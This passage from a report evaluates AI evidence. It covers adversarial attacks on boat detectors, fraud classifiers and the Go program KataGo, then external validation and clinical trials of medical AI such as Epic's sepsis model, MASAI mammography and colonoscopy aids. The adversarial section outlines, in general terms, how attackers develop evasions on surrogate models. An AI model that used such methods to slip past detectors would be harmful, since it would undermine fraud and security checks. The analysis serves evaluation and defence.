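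An attack's success also depends on the attacker's access to the detector. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested hull patterns in printable colours against cameras used to detect hostile uncrewed boats. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the detector missed 6 of 33 boats in one version and 8 of 35 in another. A detector of a different design, which the attacker hadn't used to make the pattern, missed 5% to 8%. No pattern made the software classify a hostile boat as harmless. A boat that the camera missed would still show up on radar, and the researchers assume a system that raises an alert when the two disagree. An attack can therefore fool one classifier without defeating the whole system.

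### Evasion of fraud classifiers

Fraudsters can change the amount, time or place of a payment, but they can't easily change the cardholder's history, and the altered payment still has to earn them money. They therefore have fewer possible alterations than an attacker who can change any pixel in an image. An experiment that lets the attacker alter every field may overstate the danger.

*Foe for Fraud* (2025) tests how much access to a fraud-detection model an attacker needs. The researchers take fraudulent card payments that a simple statistical model correctly flags and use full knowledge of the model to make small changes that get the payments past it. They then submit the altered payments to a random forest, a different kind of classifier trained on the same data. If the changes fool both, a criminal could develop an attack on their own model without access to the bank's. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025)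 instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the attacking program improves by trial and error.

A bank can make trial and error less likely to succeed by limiting attempts. If each altered payment has a 2% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, a fraudster with 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. If the bank blocks the card after three attempts, the chance falls to 6%. But the fraudster can buy more stolen cards, and criminals do change tactics in practice. Neither experiment includes human investigators, so they can't show whether people would have caught the payments the software missed.

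### Whether people fall for the same images

Early experiments suggested that people were immune to alterations that fool neural networks. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) altered handwritten digits so that a neural network misread them. Within a wide range of alterations, people read the altered digits about as well as the originals.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that people given little time to look at images chose the wrong category more often when the images had been altered to mislead neural networks. As a control, the researchers flipped the alteration upside down before adding it, so that it disturbed the picture equally but no longer matched its content. Unflipped alterations caused more errors, so the added noise can't explain the whole effect. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle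 adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that such alterations can slightly bias people's choices even without a time limit.

These experiments probably understate how easy people are to deceive, because the researchers designed the images to mislead machines. Someone trying to mislead a person would use other methods, such as a forged letter or a phone call impersonating a colleague. Armies developed camouflage and decoys to fool human observers long before automated detectors existed. Young adults are now worse than the best AI models at recognising AI-generated portraits. A fair comparison would measure each side's error under attacks designed for that side, and also under attacks designed for both. *VFACamou* (2026) notes that people easily spot earlier anti-detector camouflage and presents a pattern intended to deceive both drones' software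 and human observers.

A trick that fools one benefits officer may not fool the next, and an officer who becomes suspicious can warn the others. An individual's error rate doesn't capture this advantage over AI. An attacker can practise privately on a copy of a model, and whatever works on the copy works on every identical system in use.

### What a failed attack proves

The opponent's best attack is at least as good as any that researchers have tried, so every attack experiment gives a lower bound on worst-case error. A successful attack raises that bound, but failed attacks don't establish an upper bound, because nobody has tried every possible attack.

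Shrestha and colleagues cautiously report that their printed decals had no detectable effect on the software. The test could only rule out a success rate above 13.3%, and their simulations had predicted 12.1%, so the prediction may have been right. If an attack fails in all of n independent attempts, the result rules out success rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. This limit is 13.3% after 21 failures, and lowering it to 1% requires 299 failures. Even then, the limit applies only to the attack and conditions tested.

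Hartnett and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to current models and attack methods. They used one published method, explored few of the possible settings and judged some results by eye. Long public use may not reveal a system's weaknesses either. Enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its blind spots before they did.

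A report of a failed attack is more informative when it includes how much effort the attackers made, what access they had and whether they adapted to the defence. These details matter when an organisation commissions its own attackers. Tseng and colleagues used the equivalent of 1,401 days of computing on one graphics chip to train a new attacker against the version of KataGo that had been through nine rounds of defence. It won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits and had stopped improving. Another attacker won 42% of its games when KataGo searched sixteen times as much, so someone who knew only the first result might have wrongly called the program secure.

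## Medical AI tested outside the place it was built

Medical AI can lose accuracy at a new hospital, even when nobody is trying to fool it, because the hospital's scanners, patients and routines may differ from those where the training data was collected. External validation means testing a system on data from a place, time or population that its developers didn't use to build it. If clinicians judge the same cases, the test can also show whether the AI still outperforms them.

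*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) covers 171 studies, with 209,772 patients, of AI systems that regulators had approved or hospitals were already using. AI was more accurate than clinicians in the country or city where its developers built it, but not elsewhere. The P values in the table give the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if AI and clinicians were equally accurate.

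| Where the test took place | AI | Clinicians | AI's lead in points | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | 81.7% | 77.8% | 3.9 | below .001 |
| Same country or city | 82.9% | 77.3% | 5.6 | below .001 |
| Another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | −2.2 | .45 |

Clinicians scored about the same in both settings, so nearly all of the change came from the AI, whose accuracy was 8.8 points lower outside the place where it was built.

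### How much the result can support

Chen and colleagues don't report how many comparisons tested the AI outside the place it was built. That group was probably small, but its size can't be calculated from the averages. If every comparison had tested the AI either where it was built or elsewhere, the AI averages would imply that about one in seven was elsewhere. However, some comparisons must belong to neither group, because the clinicians' overall average is higher than their average in either one.

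The article also gives no confidence intervals, although the P value allows a rough estimate. A gap of 2.2 points with a P value of .45 implies a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points behind clinicians to 3.5 points ahead of them. This range is too wide to show that the two are equally accurate. A non-inferiority study tests whether the AI is worse by no more than a margin set in advance. If that margin were 5 points, this result would fail because the AI could be 8 points behind.

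Showing that location makes a difference requires testing the change in the AI's lead, which is 7.8 points. A significant lead where the AI was built and a non-significant deficit elsewhere aren't enough. The P value for the comparison where the AI was built implies a standard error of at most 1.7 points, so the change has a standard error of at most about 3.4. If location made no difference, chance would produce a change this large at most about one time in fifty. This estimate assumes that the comparisons are independent, but Chen and colleagues warn that some may not be, because several studies may have tested the same model or used the same data. Even so, the AI's lead was probably smaller in the studies done elsewhere.

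The AI's lead may have shrunk for reasons other than moving the systems. The results from where systems were built and the results from elsewhere come from different studies, with different systems, diseases and clinicians. Across the whole review, deep learning systems (neural networks with many layers) led clinicians by 5.4 points, while simpler models led by 2.1, a gap that could be due to chance. If simpler models were more common in the studies done elsewhere, the AI's lead would be smaller in those studies even if no system had lost accuracy by moving.

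When accuracy is the only measure, a difference in base rates between the home and away studies could also reverse the ranking, even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, as in the invented comparison that flipped at a base rate of 41.2%. Accuracy doesn't show whether the AI's additional errors away from home were missed diseases or false alarms.

The results by race are weaker still. For Black and multiracial patients, the AI scored 79.7% and clinicians 79.2%, with a P value of .93. Where a study didn't report race, Chen and colleagues inferred it from the country by matching World Health Organization regions to the US government's racial categories. Under this rule, all the patients in a study from one London hospital would get the same label. The comparison by race is therefore partly a comparison of countries, and an American hospital can't use it to judge how well a system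 will work for its own Black patients.

The review excluded two-thirds of the 510 studies of approved or deployed systems because they lacked the necessary information about patients or performance. Its search ended in January 2024, so it probably contains few of the large language models that doctors have since begun to use. There is little evidence about those models in real care. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites a review of more than 500 medical AI studies, only 5% of which used real patient data.

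### The same software at a new hospital

Testing one system both where it was built and elsewhere avoids the problem of comparing different systems. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed such tests of 86 algorithms published between 2015 and early 2021. Seventy did worse on outside data. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by at least 0.05 for 42 of them and by at least 0.10 for 21.

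If new data made no difference, about half of the algorithms would have done worse by chance, so the 70 that did are strong evidence of a real decline. Some of the decline might have occurred even at an identical hospital, because developers often choose the version of a system that happens to score best on their own data. The true decline could also be larger than the published one if developers were less willing to publish poor results. Yu and colleagues found no feature of the studies associated with the size of the drop, so a buyer would struggle to predict it from a published paper.

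*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), a smaller review of more recent systems, found a smaller decline, with the AUC falling by a median of about 0.03 across the six studies that met its criteria. A small change in AUC can hide a larger change in sensitivity or specificity at the threshold in use. One system for finding neck fractures had almost the same sensitivity on a new, older group of patients (86%, compared with 85% before), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%, so its rate of false alarms among people without a fracture rose about fivefold. That test included only 50 patients without fractures, but a drop of 24 points is too large to be explained by chance.

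Chen and colleagues report human scores, but for comparisons between different systems. The radiology reviews follow the same systems without measuring how well people do, and people may also find older patients' neck scans harder to read. Together, these studies make it likely that moving a system often reduces its lead over people, but they don't show by how much.

### Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American maker of patient-record software, released a model for predicting sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, the model's fact sheet put its performance at 76% to 83%, equivalent to an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model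 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

The model flagged 6,971 stays, 843 of which involved sepsis, so 12% of its flags were correct. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients it caught, but 183 had not received them in time, about one for every 38 flagged stays. The model was no substitute for the doctors, but it might have been useful as a second opinion if staff had time to check that many flags.

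Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and hadn't tuned the model to the hospital, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The threshold can't explain the low AUC, which covers all thresholds, and a higher one would have missed even more cases. The lack of tuning is a better objection. The two evaluations also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which the researchers considered imprecise. Some of the fall in AUC may come from this difference.

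The timing of the predictions mattered even more. The model's inputs included doctors' orders, such as those for antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and restricted the predictions to successively earlier periods.

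| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient. Earlier predictions are also based on less information, which may explain part of the decline. But a hospital that looked only at the first row could have credited the model with finding sepsis cases that its doctors had already found.

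In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which used a different method and which hospitals could tune on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems that had all tuned the new version. It did better than the old one at every site. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

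| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients or raise many more alarms than it expected. The AUC was lowest at the two sites with the most sepsis. Across nine hospitals, the first version also did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

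The new version also depended less on doctors having noticed the sepsis first. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. For the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors acted, depending on the site. This is the study's closest comparison with people, and it is encouraging for the AI. But the model was already sending alerts, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the study's definition of sepsis. Some alerts may therefore have been counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. The share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The results also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, in which patients met the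 criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, removed the influence of alerts by running an untuned copy of the second version silently at three hospitals near Boston. They evaluated it on the same 31,951 stays in two ways. The usual method takes each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis, or from the whole stay if the patient never developed it. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. The other method checks, hour by hour, whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours. This gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

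The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, since nobody on the ward knows which alert will be a patient's highest. Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

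By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first.

### Where doctors are scarce

Chen and colleagues argue that AI can be valuable even where it does not outperform clinicians. In regions with few specialists and long delays, a system that performed as well as a competent practitioner could help sort patients or catch missed disease. But they warn that clinicians in such places may be tired and poorly equipped, so a system that only matches them might not be good enough. They want local tests against an objective standard before hospitals use the systems.

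The data are too limited to show whether AI matches clinicians in poorer countries. In lower-middle-income countries, AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2% (P = .48). Only about eight of the studies came from those countries and none came from low-income ones, so the AI might be anywhere from 20 points behind to 10 points ahead. The clinicians also scored higher than those in richer countries, who averaged 77.5%, possibly because the studies recruited specialists, whom these regions lack. If the realistic alternative is a nurse's judgement or a wait of several months, the AI should be compared with that.

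Google tested an AI system in Thailand, which then had about 1,500 ophthalmologists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes. The system checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) compared it with the people who graded photographs for the national screening programme. The system found 97% of the cases that needed referral and the graders found 74%, but the system's specificity was slightly lower (96%, compared with 98%). The test used 25,326 images, all clear enough to grade.

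Clinics can't always get clear images. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were using the system. Many clinics couldn't darken the room where nurses took the photographs, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Slow internet connections also delayed results. These findings don't contradict the earlier figures, but those figures describe only patients whose photographs the system would accept.

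Rejected images can add to specialists' workload. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people, 100 of whom need referral, and the system has the sensitivity and specificity from the 2019 study. If every image is clear, the system refers 133 people. If it rejects the images of 200 people and the clinic refers all of them as a precaution, the total rises to about 306. Specialists would have more than twice as many patients to see, even though the system's performance on clear images hadn't changed.

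A larger field study was more favourable. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022) covers 7,651 patients screened in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 93.5% for the retina specialists who checked its work. It also found more of the serious cases, with a sensitivity of 91% compared with the specialists' 85%. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including people with ungradable images or poor eyesight.

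This study is much better evidence about use in Thailand than the 2019 benchmark, because the photographs came from working clinics and the system gave its results while patients were there. It also shows that AI doesn't always lose its advantage outside the developers' data. But specialists read every image as a safety measure, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if the system had decided alone. The accuracy figures also don't measure whether patients who needed treatment got it.

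### Trials behind cleared devices

Few medical AI devices have been tested for their effect on patients' health. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5%, to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results, and only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or the ability to function in daily life.

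| Main measure of the trial | Devices |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure | 28 |
| Process, such as the speed of work | 3 |
| Patient outcomes | 3 |

Most of the trials were also small, with 25 of the 34 enrolling 500 people or fewer and nine enrolling fewer than 100. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a linked trial.

The true number of trials is probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through the summaries the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Some of those summaries weren't accessible, and a trial that began after clearance usually wouldn't appear in them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counts 49 devices with prospective data among the 691 cleared by the end of 2023, more than Abulibdeh and colleagues found among all 1,357. Only six of the 691 reported a randomised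 trial. But Abulibdeh and colleagues classified four of their 34 trials as retrospective, meaning that they used existing records, so the 2.5% includes some weaker studies.

Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't count trials of medical devices without AI, so their figures can't show whether AI devices are tested unusually poorly. A device without a trial may still work well. Most devices reach the American market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier one. Makers don't have to show for this that a device classifies better than doctors or improves patients' health. The FDA clearance process usually doesn't test either claim, so a seller who cites clearance as proof of one is overstating the evidence.

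## Clinical trials of handing work to AI

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out what happens to patients when a hospital hands work to AI, though few medical AI devices have been tested in one. Researchers randomly choose which patients, doctors or hospitals get the AI. This makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, so a clear difference between them afterwards probably comes from the AI.

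A trial in ordinary care tests how staff and software work together, whereas a benchmark tests only the classifier. The trial's result depends on the software's threshold, who looks at which case, and how busy staff react to the output. If researchers enrol patients as they arrive, the base rate of disease matches that of ordinary care. They can also follow those patients for months or years to count the cases that both staff and software missed at first.

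### Breast screening in Sweden

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022 to either the usual reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

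*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the exams went to a single reader. That makes about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the researchers measured.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this outcome, after excluding 19 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

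| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### The 12% reduction

The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, so the rate was 12% lower with AI. Some news coverage, such as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, treated this as an established effect of the software. Hall (2026) even wrote of "significant decreases" in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*.

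The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the interval includes 1, the result does not establish a reduction. If the AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the interval for the absolute difference, which runs from 70 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women to 28 more.

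The researchers had designed the trial to show non-inferiority with a margin of 20%, so the interval's upper limit had to be below 1.20. It was 1.18. Non-inferiority was a sensible goal because a 44% cut in reading work is a good reason for a screening programme to adopt the software, even if it finds no more cancers. *Less Isn't Simple* explains, using radiotherapy trials, that doctors typically use the same design to test whether patients can safely have less treatment.

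The trial only just met its target. By a standard approximation that reproduces the published confidence interval, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have raised the upper limit to 1.21, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority, even though the AI group would still have had nine fewer interval cancers than the control group. The non-inferiority margin is also debatable. It corresponds to about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women, and a programme with plenty of radiologists might be less willing to accept that risk than one with a severe shortage.

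The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89), larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48) or of more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions. Even for the aggressive types, where the relative difference was largest, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

### The additional cancers

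The evidence that AI-supported reading found more cancers at screening is much stronger. The detection rate was 29% higher (confidence interval 9% to 51%). Sensitivity, which this trial defined as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, rose by 6.7 percentage points.

Part of that rise comes from additional cancers found at screening without a matching fall in interval cancers. The published rates imply about 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. Unless chance made the groups unequal, most of the additional cancers would otherwise have been found after the two years of follow-up or at the next screening, or would never have made the woman ill. Finding cancers that would never have caused illness is called overdiagnosis, and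 it exposes women to treatment they don't need. If the software had found 75 more cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the additional cancers represent a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Earlier detection is therefore a plausible explanation, but a tumour's size and type can't show how it would have developed. Fewer cancers in the AI group at the next screening round would suggest that the software had found them early. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the trial's three published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

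### What MASAI did not test

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial can't show how safe it would be for software to clear exams alone, as a German company's software is now allowed to do in Europe. The software in MASAI also both sorted the exams and marked the images, so a programme that adopted only the sorting couldn't count on the same results.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that came closer to testing AI alone. The software and radiologists read the same exams, so no woman's result depended on the software alone. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2% fewer, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more. Both results met the trial's standard for non-inferiority.

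In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a radiologist from Barcelona listed other limits of MASAI. The trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. In studies of routine use elsewhere, radiologists also found more cancers with AI. In Germany, they found 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 after the national programme introduced AI. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences between the women or other changes in screening may explain some of the gain.

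The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Under the MASAI rule, the share of these cancers going to only one reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. However, both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, and nobody has measured how the new scores would change radiologists' own reading. Many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, so they could compare versions as they upgrade.

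### Polyp detection in trials and in routine use

Colonoscopy allows a closer comparison between trials and ordinary practice. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

| Evidence | Without software | With software | Gain in points |
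|---|---|---|---|
| 44 randomised trials, pooled | 36.7% | 44.7% | 8.0 |
| Eight non-randomised studies, pooled | 38% | 44% | 6 |
| US veterans' hospitals | 50.7% (before) | 54.9% (after) | 4.9, allowing for a fall of 0.7 at control hospitals |
| German private practices, randomised | 32.9% | 34.5% | 1.6 |

The first row comes from *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*. The second describes eight studies of everyday use, which The Hospitalist's *Jury is still out on CADe* reports as evidence that the software fails outside trials. The researchers who analyzed those studies suspected that doctors in trials feel pressure to show that the software works, because they know when it is on. But the detection rate in the eight studies was 1.11 times as high with the software as without it, and the confidence interval ran from 0.97 to 1.28. That interval includes both 1, which would mean no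 effect, and 1.21, the ratio in the pooled trials. The eight studies therefore can't rule out either that the software is useless in everyday use or that it works as well as it did in trials.

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) has since narrowed the range with a much larger study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies. US veterans' hospitals received the software in a random order, and the study compared 42 hospitals that had it with 97 that were still waiting. Doctors could use the software or ignore it, so the result reflects the effect of making it available.

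The detection rate rose by about 10% relative to the control hospitals. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a "22% higher likelihood", but 22% is the increase in the odds, which is much larger than the increase in the rate when about half of patients have an adenoma. The hospitals used a device called GI Genius. In randomised trials, the detection rate was 15% higher with this device (interval 8% to 22%), according to *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*. Most of the trial benefit therefore seems to have carried over to routine use.

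Doctors at veterans' hospitals improved by similar amounts whether they had found many adenomas or few beforehand. This counts against the idea that software helps only weaker doctors, though two randomised trials seem to support that idea. The German trial in the table, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, involved ten very experienced doctors and found no significant gain, but with 914 patients it couldn't rule out a gain of 5 points. In Taiwan, *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found a significant gain only in an exploratory subgroup of patients who had tested positive for blood in their stool. That gain came from tiny adenomas and led to more frequent follow-up examinations.

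Finding more adenomas matters to patients mainly if it prevents cancer. Doctors who find more of them tend to have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, but the extra growths found with software may be less dangerous than the ones doctors already find. The veterans' hospitals detected no more cancers with the software, and the researchers had no data on the size of the adenomas. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* reports that a study of US patient records found fewer cancers between colonoscopies after AI came into use. But the study compared 2015–2019 with 2022–2025, and much else in colonoscopy could have changed between those periods. The veterans' health service nevertheless decided to buy the devices for all its hospitals.

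### Certified software that saved time

Prof. Valmed is a language model that European regulators have certified for medical diagnosis. In a 2026 trial called ALLIANCE, 82 doctors at seven institutions in Germany and Norway tried to diagnose three rheumatic diseases from published case descriptions. Half of them could use Prof. Valmed, and the rest used their normal resources. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that the doctors with the software took 94 seconds per case and the others took 206. The leading diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases for the doctors with the software and 35.0% for the others.

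Doctors in both groups also gave a diagnosis before consulting anything, and about 22% of the first group's answers and 23% of the second group's were correct (Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026)). The software therefore helped, but ordinary references helped just as much. Comparing doctors before and after they used the software, with no control group, would have made the whole improvement appear to come from AI.

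Halving the time per case could help a busy clinic a lot. But each group gave only about 120 answers, so accuracy with the software could plausibly be ten percentage points higher or lower than without it. There were also only three cases, so choosing different diseases could have changed the result. Doctors who used the software were on average 57% confident in their answers, but only 33% of the answers were correct. A doctor who is wrongly confident may not order the test that would reveal the mistake.

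Prof. Valmed alone also scored 33.3%, so it had no advantage in accuracy to offer. Sánchez describes another trial, in which fifty American doctors worked through complex written cases with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning, but it didn't measurably help the doctors, whose median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it. Medical students may gain more. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. The students with the model took longer over each case, 505 seconds compared with 287.

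### Members of the public with chatbots

A randomised study of 1,298 people in Britain found an even larger gap between a model's own score and its users' scores. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine having the symptoms in one of ten written scenarios. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

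When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right option 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right option less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as these users at choosing the right option and significantly better at naming conditions.

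The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full text, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People then left about half of the relevant suggestions out of their final answers. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, about a third of them correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

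The scoring may have exaggerated the gap for naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was relevant, which favours long lists, and people named only 1.3 conditions on average. The gap in choosing what to do was smaller, and the scoring can't explain it because everyone picked one option. The participants also weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe the symptoms more carefully or panic and describe them worse.

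Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. The models usually earned passing scores on related questions from medical licensing exams, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on those questions while its users scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

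Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and today's models are far stronger. These models may ask better questions and give more consistent advice, which would address some of the failures. A higher exam score alone wouldn't show this, so a developer who wants to claim that a new chatbot helps the public would have to repeat the test with people.

### Whether the pair beats either partner

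Claims that AI beats doctors are based on comparing AI alone with doctors alone, but most hospitals plan to have doctors work with the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

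Whether combining people and AI improved results depended on which partner was stronger. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that combinations gained 0.46 over the better partner when people were stronger and lost 0.54 when the AI was. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update with newer systems, found a similar pattern, with combinations beating people alone by 0.53 but falling 0.35 short of the better partner. The studies varied widely, so these averages poorly predict results in any particular workplace.

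A little algebra shows why it is hard to improve on a strong AI. Let A be the AI's accuracy and r the share of cases in which the AI is wrong and the person is right. Suppose the person overrides the AI in a share u of those cases, but also replaces a share w of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones. Then

accuracy of the pair = A + r × u − A × w

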